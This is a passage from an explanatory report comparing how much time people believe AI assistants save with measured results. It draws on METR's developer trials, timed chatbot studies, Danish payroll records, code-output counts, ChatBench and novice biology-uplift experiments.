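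The trial may also have missed the most enthusiastic AI users, because joining meant working without AI on half their tasks. One participant said afterwards that they would be unlikely to join another such study for this reason. In a later trial, so many developers refused to work without AI that METR (2026) considers that trial's results unreliable.

Most of these objections concern the slowdown and don't explain the perception gap. Even if hourly pay or inexperience slowed the developers down, they still believed that they had been fast. The exception is that they may have done more work when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code, relative to the forecast length of the tasks, with AI available. Taking 19% more time to write 47% more code means writing about 24% more code per hour, almost exactly the speed gain they reported. If all the extra code had been useful, they would have been right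 that the same work would have taken longer without AI.

There are reasons to doubt that extra work caused the slowdown. The difference in the amount of code could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). AI can also write long-winded code that does nothing extra, and automatic tools can generate whole files. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, whereas extra work should have slowed them down more. Still, the trial fixed the list of tasks but not the exact amount of work in each, so some of the 39 points may not be a mistake.

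The measured times also came from the developers' own notes. Where screen recordings were available, the slowdown was 24% according to the notes and 25% according to the recordings. The developers could therefore record accurately how long a task took, but they misjudged how long it would have taken without the assistant, or how the two times compared.

### Simple tasks with a chatbot

METR's participants were specialists doing work that took hours. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary American adults on tasks that take a minute or two. Its three studies had 2,691 participants in total. The researchers registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

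The researchers wrote 12 kinds of task, each with an easy and a difficult version. One easy task was to add 27 and 56, and the difficult version was to add seven numbers. In other tasks, people had to find a spelling mistake, name an Olympic medallist, summarise a passage or write a product review. The AI was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, in a chat window on the same page as the task.

For the main comparison, 600 people read tasks and predicted how long each would take. Half predicted times for working alone and with AI, and the other half for working alone and with help from another person. Then 1,001 people did the tasks. Each person was randomly assigned either to work alone or to send the chatbot at least one message, and a hidden timer recorded how long they took.

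| | Predicted | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds | 5.3 too high |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 42.9 too low |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds | 48.2 too high |

Nearly 90% of the perception gap comes from people underestimating how long tasks take with AI. Their predictions for working alone did not differ significantly from the actual times. The developers in METR's study seem to have made the same mistake in their forecasts, although their tasks were about 80 times as long.

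People may have underestimated how long it takes to use a chatbot. Writing the prompt took an average of 48.7 seconds, longer than they had expected the whole task to take, and 41% of the prompts were copied from the instructions. Reading and using the answer took another 37.6 seconds. People expected human help to save less time. Those told by Yu and colleagues that a highly intelligent participant would assist them predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds.

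On the easy tasks, people took 60.2 seconds alone and 70.2 with AI. If easy and difficult tasks counted equally in the overall averages, the difficult ones took about 127 seconds alone and 102 with AI. AI saved a significant amount of time on six of the 24 tasks, including 89 seconds on a five-sentence product review. It added time on five, including 31 seconds on naming a medallist. The overall saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

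AI did make the tasks feel easier. Participants rated their effort on a seven-point scale after each task, and the average fell from 2.36 without AI to 1.74 with it. People had predicted a fall of 0.90 points, so they overestimated this benefit too, but for a different reason. They correctly predicted the effort of working with AI but overestimated the effort of working alone.

This may help explain why people believe that AI saves time when it doesn't. Yu and colleagues cite research showing that the sense of time depends on how pleasant and demanding an activity is. Someone who finds a task less tiring with AI may conclude that it was also quicker. The study did not test this directly, because its participants didn't estimate afterwards how long a task had taken.

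### Does using AI correct the mistake?

Developers in METR's trial hardly learned from experience how much time AI saves. They predicted a saving of 24% before the tasks and estimated 20% after them.

Yu and colleagues tested how experience affects people's choice to use AI in a study of 592 people. Some did two tasks with AI, others did two alone, and a control group filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. People who had started alone were no less likely to use AI than the control group, so the difference seems to come from having just used AI.

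After the last task, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that working alone was faster. Both groups tended to agree, but those who had started with AI agreed 0.34 points less. Participants who chose AI did take about seven seconds longer than those who worked alone, though this comparison is weaker because participants chose for themselves whether to use AI.

Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI makes people worse at judging it and could lead them to rely on it more and more. The evidence for a lasting effect is thin, because participants made their choices only minutes after their first tasks. They also rated the speed of AI after choosing whether to use it, so some may have been justifying their choice. The experiment does show that a few minutes' experience was not enough to correct their beliefs.

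People also used AI more than others had said they would. In a separate study, 498 participants could use the chatbot for any of four tasks, and they did so 47% of the time, whereas only 33% of the answers in the prediction sample had favoured AI. For the easy tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. Hardly anyone said they would want AI's help to find another word for "enjoy", but 54% of those given that task used it. Some may have been curious or checking an answer they already had, and the chat window was right below the answer box.

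All three studies used tasks that people could do alone in under five minutes, where the effort of writing a prompt easily outweighs the benefit. The larger saving on the difficult tasks suggests that AI would help more with longer ones. The results also come from assistants used in a chat window, and an assistant that already has the document open would need less explanation.

The predicted and actual times came largely from different groups, so the study compared averages and did not check any individual's prediction against their own time. Participants on a paid research website may also work differently from people who care about the result. The study measured expectations, whereas most surveys of time saved ask people to look back. METR's exit survey is more relevant to those surveys, although it consists of one question put to 16 people.

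### Satisfaction and performance in older research

Long before chatbots, usability researchers disagreed about whether people prefer the systems they perform best with. Nielsen and Levy analyzed 57 studies and found that people did about three-quarters of the time. Frøkjær, Hertzum and Hornbæk found no correlation among satisfaction, speed and accuracy, and argued in 2000 that researchers should therefore measure satisfaction separately from the other two.

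For *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, Hornbæk and Law (2007) asked researchers for the raw data from 386 studies and obtained usable data for 73. These studies covered tasks such as pointing with a mouse, searching for information and navigating a menu.

| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and speed | 0.25 |
| Speed and satisfaction | 0.20 |
| Accuracy and satisfaction | 0.16 |
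| Users' impression of their speed and actual speed | 0.30 (five studies, not distinguishable from zero) |
| Users' impression of their accuracy and actual accuracy | 0.22 (six studies, not distinguishable from zero) |

A correlation of 0.20 is weak. If satisfaction and speed both follow a bell curve, the more satisfied of two randomly chosen users will also be the faster one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Poor questionnaires can explain only a little of this weakness. Answers were less consistent on questionnaires that researchers had written themselves than on standard ones, but correcting for that would raise the correlation only to about 0.23.

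On average, people were about 20% faster with the interface they preferred than with the one they didn't. A person's rating can be a poor guide to their own performance, but the average of enough ratings can still show which product is better. Nielsen and Levy's result suggests that the average would favor the wrong product perhaps a quarter of the time.

Other researchers found closer links between satisfaction and performance. *Correlations Among Prototypical Usability Metrics* (2009) argued in reply that the usual measures all reflect a general quality of usability, which has an objective and a subjective side. According to *Usability and User Experience Design and Evaluation* (2021), this kind of analysis found strong correlations in a large set of industrial usability studies. Hornbæk and Law had already discussed a smaller data set in which satisfaction and task completion had a correlation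 of about 0.5. They thought this correlation was higher partly because those researchers asked about satisfaction after every task, while most studies ask only once or twice. Even with a correlation of 0.5, the more satisfied of two users would be the better performer only about two-thirds of the time.

This research shows that satisfaction was an unreliable sign of speed even with software simpler than AI assistants, where users could usually see whether a task had worked. None of the research involved AI assistants, and its correlations cannot show whether people overestimate a benefit.

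### Could people make better estimates?

Asking about each task soon after it ends seems sensible. METR held its exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers had time to forget. Asking separately for the time with AI and the time without it would also show which estimate people get wrong. But splitting the question does not by itself make the estimates accurate, since METR's developers forecast both times for every task and still expected to save 24%.

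Rewards for accuracy did not help the outside experts much. METR offered most of them up to $50 for a prediction close to the true result, and they were still further off than the developers. But they had never done the tasks, so the same offer might work better for people judging their own work.

A more promising method is to compare forecasts with measured times. The developers had forecast that the tasks they later did with AI would take 116 minutes without it, but those tasks took about 135. The tasks they did by hand took slightly less time than forecast. Comparing these figures would have suggested that AI was slowing the developers down. A claims clerk could do the same by writing down how long each report should take by hand, tossing a coin to decide whether to use the assistant, and timing herself.

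She would need a lot of reports. METR's 246 tasks gave an interval from 2% to 39% more time. A single developer did about 15 of them, and if that person's times varied as much as the whole group's, the interval for that developer would run from about 36% less time to more than twice as long. One developer would need nearly 200 tasks, or about ten weeks of full-time work, to detect a 19% slowdown. Differences between tasks hide the effect even from someone who keeps careful records, which may be another reason why experience teaches people so little about how much time AI saves them. An office could find out much sooner by pooling the records of all its clerks.

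Neither METR's trial nor the studies by Yu and colleagues tested whether any of these methods improves people's estimates. A direct test would be to show a random half of the participants their own timings with and without AI, then compare both halves' later estimates with the measured benefit.

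## Do measurements taken at work agree with what people report?

The developers in METR's study misjudged how much time AI saved them, but there were only 16 of them and they used tools from early 2025. Other researchers have since looked for the reported savings where they should appear, such as in payroll records and counts of finished software. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and ran into a problem that grows as people depend more on AI.

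### METR's trial of late 2025

Ten developers from the early 2025 trial returned, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller and newer ones. The median developer had ten years' experience. The procedure was much the same as before, and the data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
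|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

METR reports the later results as "speedups" of −18% and −4%, which is easy to misread. The figures are changes in time taken, so on average both groups were faster with AI, by factors of 1.22 and 1.04. Both intervals for the change in time include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group. In *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026), a software blogger complains that people were sharing the 18% as proof of a productivity boost, which METR had not claimed.

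The change from 19% more time to 18% less is larger than chance would usually produce between two independent results. But the 19% is an average over all 16 original developers, and the six who did not return may have differed from the ten who did. METR thinks, partly from talking to participants, that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it treats its own data as only very weak evidence of how much more.

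The speed gains measured in the trial are far below those that technical workers reported in METR's survey in early 2026. The workers reported a median gain of 3x, which would mean 67% less time. Even the favourable end of the interval for returning developers was 38% less time, or a gain of 1.6x. The survey covered different people, and their answers could include work they would never have done by hand. The trial probably missed many of the tasks where AI helps most.

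### Missing developers and missing tasks

METR considers the results unreliable mainly because people avoided working without AI. Some developers declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to put up with the inconvenience, but it thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more.

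Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The true average saving is

(60 × 5% + 40 × 50%) / 100 = 23%

If the developer withholds 30 of the 40 tasks that suit AI, a trial of the remaining 70 will find

(60 × 5% + 10 × 50%) / 70 ≈ 11%

The coin toss still gives a fair comparison, but only for those 70 tasks.

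To correct the result, METR would need to know what share of tasks developers withheld and how much time AI would have saved on them. If h is the share withheld, then

true saving = (1 − h) × measured saving + h × saving on withheld tasks

METR doesn't know what share of tasks developers withheld or how much time AI would have saved on them. Between 30% and 50% of developers withheld some tasks, but many of them may have withheld only a few. If the new recruits held back a tenth of their tasks and AI would have halved the time for those, their 4% saving would become about 9%. If they held back three-tenths, it would become about 18%. METR believes that only a minority of developers and tasks are missing, which would limit the error.

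The formula treats every task as equally long. One participant described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose this developer submits ten two-hour tasks on which AI saves 5%, and withholds one 20-hour task of this kind. The trial would measure a 5% saving, but AI would save 19 of the 40 total hours, or almost half. But the developer might never have spent 20 hours on that task without AI. If so, the 18 hours "saved" are like the time people save on apps they would not otherwise have built.

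Refusing to work without AI shows that developers value it, but doesn't show that they judge its speed correctly. Another participant likened working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison may be about effort as much as time, and Yu and colleagues found that AI made tasks feel easier even when it saved little time. Still, METR's developers had some idea in early 2025 where AI would help most, so AI probably would have saved more time on the tasks they later withheld than on the rest.

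The recorded times had problems too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running. If an agent takes 40 minutes to fix a bug but needs only 10 minutes of attention, recording 40 makes AI look slow, while recording 10 can leave out the time lost switching back and forth. Some people were also less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working by hand look quicker than it is. Other developers wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other, so they weren't always timing the same work.

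### Other ways to measure the effect

METR lists six alternatives but states the drawbacks of only some. The other drawbacks in the table follow from how each design works.

| Design | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay | More people accept working without AI | Costs more per hour and leaves less time for habits to change |
| Tasks that the researchers set | Nobody can withhold the tasks that suit AI | Developers no longer do their own work, so the choice of tasks can decide the result |
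| Each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing | No reason to withhold particular tasks | More people refuse to join, and the trial needs far more of them |
| Records of ordinary work | Very large samples, and nobody has to give up AI | Chance no longer decides who uses AI |
| Questionnaires combined with studies of how people spend their time | Can ask about value as well as speed | People still have to imagine working without AI |
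| Tests of agents working alone | Researchers can repeat them for every new model | Cannot show how much a person gains |

Assigning each developer to only one condition makes the estimate less precise, because developers can't be compared with themselves. Suppose 56 developers took part, 28 in each group, and their average times per task had a standard deviation of 40% of the overall average. The margin of error on the difference would be 2 × 40% × √(2/28), or about 21 percentage points. An 18% saving would be too small to detect, however many tasks each person did.

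Assigning the tasks is the most complete solution to withholding, but it brings back the weakness of the earlier experiments, whose set exercises had little in common with maintaining a large project. Higher pay may be the best way to keep the original design, though it would have to rise as people become more reluctant to work without AI.

METR's survey of technical workers is an example of the questionnaire approach. Records of ordinary work have produced the most evidence, and they let researchers follow thousands of people for years.

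### Reported savings and Danish payrolls

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) compared what Danish workers said about AI chatbots with what their employers paid them. They surveyed 11 occupations in which they expected chatbots to matter most, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they invited 115,000 people and received about 25,000 complete responses. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, could match each response to monthly records of the person's earnings and hours.

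Humlum and Vestergaard estimated time saved by combining how often people used a chatbot with how many minutes they said it saved on a day of use. For example, someone who uses one weekly and saves between 15 and 60 minutes each time counts as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6% of five eight-hour days. Users saved 3.0% of their working hours on average, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. About six in ten respondents had used a chatbot for work, so the average over all respondents is a little under 2%. This is close to what the American surveys of 2026 found, although those cover every occupation and newer tools.

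In the payroll records, users earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 4% more if it did not. But these gaps existed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared changes in pay, a method known as difference-in-differences. If users' pay rises by 6% over two years and non-users' pay also rises by 6%, the estimated effect of AI is zero, even though users still earn more.

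The researchers found that chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and they could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Pay had not risen detectably even for people who used chatbots every day or who said they saved more than an hour on each day of use.

The study's measure of time is recorded hours, not how long tasks take, although Fortune (2025) described an earlier version as finding a negligible effect on "time and money". A clerk with a 37-hour contract who finishes her reports early on Friday still has 37 hours on her payslip. Among users who said they saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure. If these answers are right, recorded hours would not have fallen even if every reported saving was real.

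Pay is a weak test for a similar reason, because the employer may keep most of the benefit. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in the earlier version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), that workers received only 3% to 7% of their productivity gains as higher earnings. At that rate, a 3% gain in productivity would raise pay by 0.1% to 0.2%, far too little for the study to detect. The payroll data rule out only that users received more than about two-thirds of a 3% gain as higher pay.

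The people who report the largest time savings provide a better test. Someone who uses a chatbot daily and saves more than an hour each time counts as saving 90 minutes a day, or 19% of their working time. If such people got through that much more work, their employers either had not noticed by the end of 2024 or were not paying them more for it. Humlum and Vestergaard accept that workers may overestimate the benefits, and cite METR's early 2025 trial, but doubt that overestimation is the whole explanation.

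Reports and records agree closely on one question, whether chatbots have affected people's earnings. When asked, 97.7% of users and 99.5% of non-users said no. People can check their pay on a payslip, so respondents who seem unreliable about time saved may still be quite reliable about things they can look up.

The survey also found new work that an estimate of time saved can leave out. Among users whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% had taken on new tasks because of them, and the share was about twice as high where employers did promote them. Roughly a third of the new tasks related to AI involved checking its output or making sure people used it properly. One in ten teachers who had never used a chatbot also reported extra work, largely from dealing with their students' use of AI, and asking only users about time saved would miss this work.

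Experiments in some of the same occupations often find productivity gains of more than 15%. In an earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard attribute the difference partly to experimenters tending to study occupations where AI helps most, and partly to workplaces offering less support than experiments do. The experiments also measure gains on particular tasks, not over the whole week. If AI saves 15% of the time on tasks that fill a fifth of the week, it saves 3% of the week.

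These data end in 2024, before programming agents became common. Comparing users with non-users would also miss any effect on pay that was equal for both groups, though the non-users' own answers suggest any such effect was small.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, as measured by the number of merged pull requests (accepted code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026, along with logs of who used AI and how much.

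Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Not all of that increase is due to AI, and the estimate of AI's effect shrinks as the comparison becomes stricter.

| Comparison | Pull requests, compared with before |
|---|---|
| All active developers, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09x |
| Each developer before and after starting to use AI, allowing for one company-wide change after the announcement | 1.72x |
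| The same, but allowing for everything that affected all developers in a given month | 1.46x |

He and colleagues prefer the strictest figure, 1.46x. If the company reorganised its teams in March and everyone's count rose by a tenth, the 2.09x figure would include that rise as an effect of AI, while the 1.46x figure would not. But developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, and people who produce more code for other reasons also accumulate more use of AI. Two other statistical methods, which average over all the months since each developer started, give increases of only 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but acknowledge that its size is uncertain.

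The increase was gradual. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they started using AI, and most of the remaining increase came as they used it more. This may be due to practice or to better models, since Anthropic released three major models during the study, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real release dates.

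Once a company rewards a count, people may find ways to raise it without doing more work. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting changes into smaller ones, though AI's code can be long-winded, so the growth is weaker evidence than it seems. Developers were active on about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, but many of the additional fixes may repair faults that AI introduced, which He and colleagues could not check without records of the original faults.

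The count also left out the effect on code reviewers. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic review filled the gap. The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but that figure would miss faults that take longer to surface.

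He and colleagues did not ask the developers how productive they felt, so the study cannot show whether perceived gains matched measured ones. Their 1.46x falls within the range of value gains that METR's respondents reported, from 1.4x to 2x, which makes those answers more plausible than the early 2025 trial alone would suggest. But the 1.46x measures pull requests rather than value, and the company was unusually well suited to using AI, with no limits on spending. AI raised output by 44% in code repositories that the company had created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was 12% and could have been due to chance, which fits METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on large, long-established projects.

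### From written code to software that people use

Suppose a claims clerk writes 20 reports a week, and an assistant cuts the time for each from 60 minutes to 50. She saves 200 minutes, enough to write four more. But a supervisor has to approve every report and only has time for 20 a week. The four extra reports join a queue, and customers receive no more decisions than before. If the assistant's drafts take longer to check, customers may receive fewer. The clerk can therefore be right that she saves ten minutes a report even though the office's records accurately show no rise in output.

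Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this kind of bottleneck among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. A comparison within the same year would have been risky because many developers who appear not to use AI use it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: code autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

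| What they counted | With AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases (versions ready for people to use) | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Someone who counted lines of code would conclude that AI had made developers 17 times as productive.

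Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by how poorly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, extra code cannot make up for a shortage of review at all, and higher values mean that it can do so more easily. A simplified version of their model, with two equally important stages, is

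output = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here A is the amount of AI-assisted work people produce as a multiple of what they produced before, and H is the same multiple for the human work that follows. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises to 1.24 times its old level. Even if A became infinite, output would reach only 1.26 times that level. If code could fully replace review, so that ρ were 1, output would rise to 1.9 times with A at 2.8. The equal weights are invented, and the full model has more stages, but the calculation shows why speeding up an already fast stage adds little output.

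The shrinking effect resembles the gap between speed gain and value gain in METR's survey, although releases are only a rough measure of value. Developers who say AI has tripled their speed could be right even if their company releases hardly any more software.

Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number has generally grown since mid-2025, though it hardly changed on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to attract even a modest audience. MIT Sloan's summary of the research reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the extra releases. The data cannot show whether the added apps are poor or people need more time to discover them.

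Releases and downloads can also understate what AI contributes. If a team publishes a new version on the first of every month, AI cannot raise its number of releases, even if it helps the team fix more faults. Improving an existing app doesn't add to the count of new apps either. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data leave out most software that companies write for their own use. For example, a bank that used AI to improve its fraud checks might save its customers a lot of money without adding anything to an app store.

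Counts of activity, such as characters typed in JetBrains' logs or lines of code on GitHub, tend to be wrong in the other direction. In the insurance office, the most useful record might be the number of claims settled correctly and not reopened within six months. That number would reflect the assistant's help in making better decisions as well as faster ones, but the office would have to wait six months for the result, and by then the vendor might have replaced the model.

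## If a model can do a task alone, can people get it to do the task for them?

A task-completion study may take only an afternoon, while an office that judges an assistant by how many claims it settles correctly may wait months for results. Researchers can also give the same tasks to the model alone and compare the results, which shows how much of the model's ability people manage to use.

### Three scores for the same task

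Suppose the office has 100 old claims with known settlements. Its clerks settle 50 of them correctly without the model, which is the person-alone score. The model receives the full file for each claim and settles 80 correctly, which is the model-alone score. Clerks who use the model settle 70 correctly, which is the person-with-model score.

The assistant raised the clerks' score by 20 points, so it is useful to them. But the office would have got ten more claims right by sending the files straight to the model and accepting every answer.

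Points can go missing at two stages. A clerk may describe the claim incompletely, so that the model answers a slightly different question, or she may reject an answer that was right. Let c be how often the model gives her the correct answer, a how often she accepts a correct answer, and r how often she gets the claim right when the model hasn't. Then

person-with-model score = c × a + (1 − c) × r

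If her summaries lower the model's success rate from 80% to 70%, and she accepts 90% of its correct answers and corrects a quarter of its wrong ones, the score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.25, or about 70%. If she pasted in the whole file, accepted 95% of the correct answers and corrected 40% of the wrong ones, the score would be 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 84%, which is higher than either could reach alone.

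That seems unusual. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

### ChatBench: exam questions turned into conversations

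To compare all three scores on a well-known benchmark, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, turned 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU into conversations. The study worked as follows:

1. They chose questions on mathematics at three levels, physics and moral judgement, and removed faulty ones.
2. They put each question to two models 50 times. One was GPT-4o and the other was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model from Meta. The models saw the whole question with its answer options and could reply at any length.
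3. They recruited 650 people in the United States through Prolific and paid them a flat fee plus ten cents for each correct answer. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with one of the models, which appeared as an unnamed chatbot.
4. About half had to try each of the nine questions alone before opening the chat. The rest could go straight to it.
5. They disabled copying and pasting of the question, so people had to type it out or put it in their own words.

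The main study and two pilot studies produced 7,336 conversations. The table covers only the main study, and only the people who could go straight to the chat. People who tried alone first had scores within six points of those shown.

| Subject | Person alone (GPT-4o group) | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone (Llama group) | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
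| Elementary mathematics | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High school mathematics | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College mathematics | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Conceptual physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral scenarios | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

Both models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so the percentages are out of date. In mathematics and physics, people with GPT-4o did significantly better than people alone and significantly worse than GPT-4o alone. In high school mathematics, for example, GPT-4o alone scored 44 points higher than people alone, while people using it scored 29 points higher.

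People using Llama mostly did about as well as Llama did alone. The exception was moral scenarios, where people scored 79% alone and Llama scored only 49%. People using Llama scored 72%, so Llama's weak answers may have lowered their score, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.18). Chance clearly affects these figures, since the two groups scored 28% and 40% in college mathematics when they answered without a model.

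Chang and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy when it works alone fails to predict the accuracy of people using it. The two scores differed by ten points on average across the ten combinations of subject and model. Predictions were worse for single questions, where the correlation between the two scores was about 0.45. It should have been around 0.9 if people had simply received the model's usual answers. Even a formula that used both the model's score and the score of people working without it on each question explained only 30% to 40% of the variation.

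The gap between the models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o was 25 points better than Llama when both worked alone, but only nine points better when people went straight to the chat and five points better when people tried the task alone first. A company that wants a small model to run on a phone might choose differently after seeing the results with people.

How a tester questions the model affects the result almost as much as whether a person is involved. Many leaderboards make the model reply with a single letter, which leaves it no room to work through the problem. GPT-4o's score in high school mathematics fell from 85% with free replies to about 50% with single-letter replies. People using GPT-4o scored 70%, well above its single-letter score but well below its free-reply score. On average, the single-letter scores differed from the scores of people using the model by 21 points,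 twice the difference for free replies.

### Where the right answers went missing

Chang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the conversations. Only 34% resembled the benchmark, meaning that the person asked roughly the original question, the model answered it, and the person submitted that answer.

The most revealing cases are questions that a model got right in all 50 attempts alone but a person using it got wrong.

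| What the model told these people | GPT-4o (over 300 conversations) | Llama (116 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

When people ended up with a wrong answer, it was usually because they never received the right one, and less often because they ignored it. In 69% of these conversations with GPT-4o, the person's first real message did not closely rephrase the question. People often asked something related but different, and left out a number or condition that the problem depended on.

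Disabling copy and paste must have contributed to this. Someone who can paste an exam question into the chat sends the model exactly what the benchmark does. Chang and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that people's real questions are usually in their heads, so there is nothing to paste. That is fair for a person with a worrying symptom or a vague idea for a spreadsheet, but less so for a claims clerk with a file open on her screen, who would probably score closer to what the model scores alone.

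People working with a model also sometimes correctly answered questions that it almost never got right alone. In nearly half of these successful conversations, the model had given them the correct answer, apparently because the question was worded differently. Some of the other successes may have been luck, since a random guess among the four options is right a quarter of the time.

Overall, the models helped more than they harmed. Among people who first tried each question alone, 54% of wrong answers became right after the chat and 10% of right answers became wrong. At those rates, someone who scores 55% alone would reach 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.54, or about 74%. Someone who scores 90% alone would drop to 86%, although the true rates surely differ between strong and weak participants.

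### Novices and biology

Chang and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes on each question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave people with little experience of biology much harder problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants could use ordinary internet searches in both conditions, and in one they could also use several of the best models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

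Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 5% accuracy means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of 18%. Accuracy was about three and a half times as high with the models, which is still a very large gain.

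The novices did better with the models than without them on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the eighth, everyone received a research paper containing much of what they needed, and results with and without the models did not differ significantly. The novices compared less favorably with models working alone.

| Test | Novices with models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 28% | novices without AI 5%, experts 22% |
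| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | novices without AI 10%, experts 31%, average model alone 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | experts 33%, models alone 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | models alone 61% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | average model alone 11%, best model alone 21% |

On most tests, the best model alone scored higher than novices using models. That is a demanding standard, because the novices could not know in advance which model would do best on each test. When their models disagreed, they had to choose, and about half expressed uncertainty. Most also tried to check the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, as expected when the models know much more than the person. Deferring would have hurt them on a test where the models were usually wrong.

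The novices' clearest win over the models, on Humanity's Last Exam, is doubtful. A few participants found questions from that test posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for it early. The comparison with experts isn't quite fair either, since the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Only ten people, none with a scientific background, answered the written questions, so a different ten might have done noticeably better or worse.

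Using the models also made the novices more confident, though not always with good reason. When they said they were 100% sure, people with models scored about 45% and people without them scored about 35%.

Although a model can supply a full written answer, somebody still has to do laboratory work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

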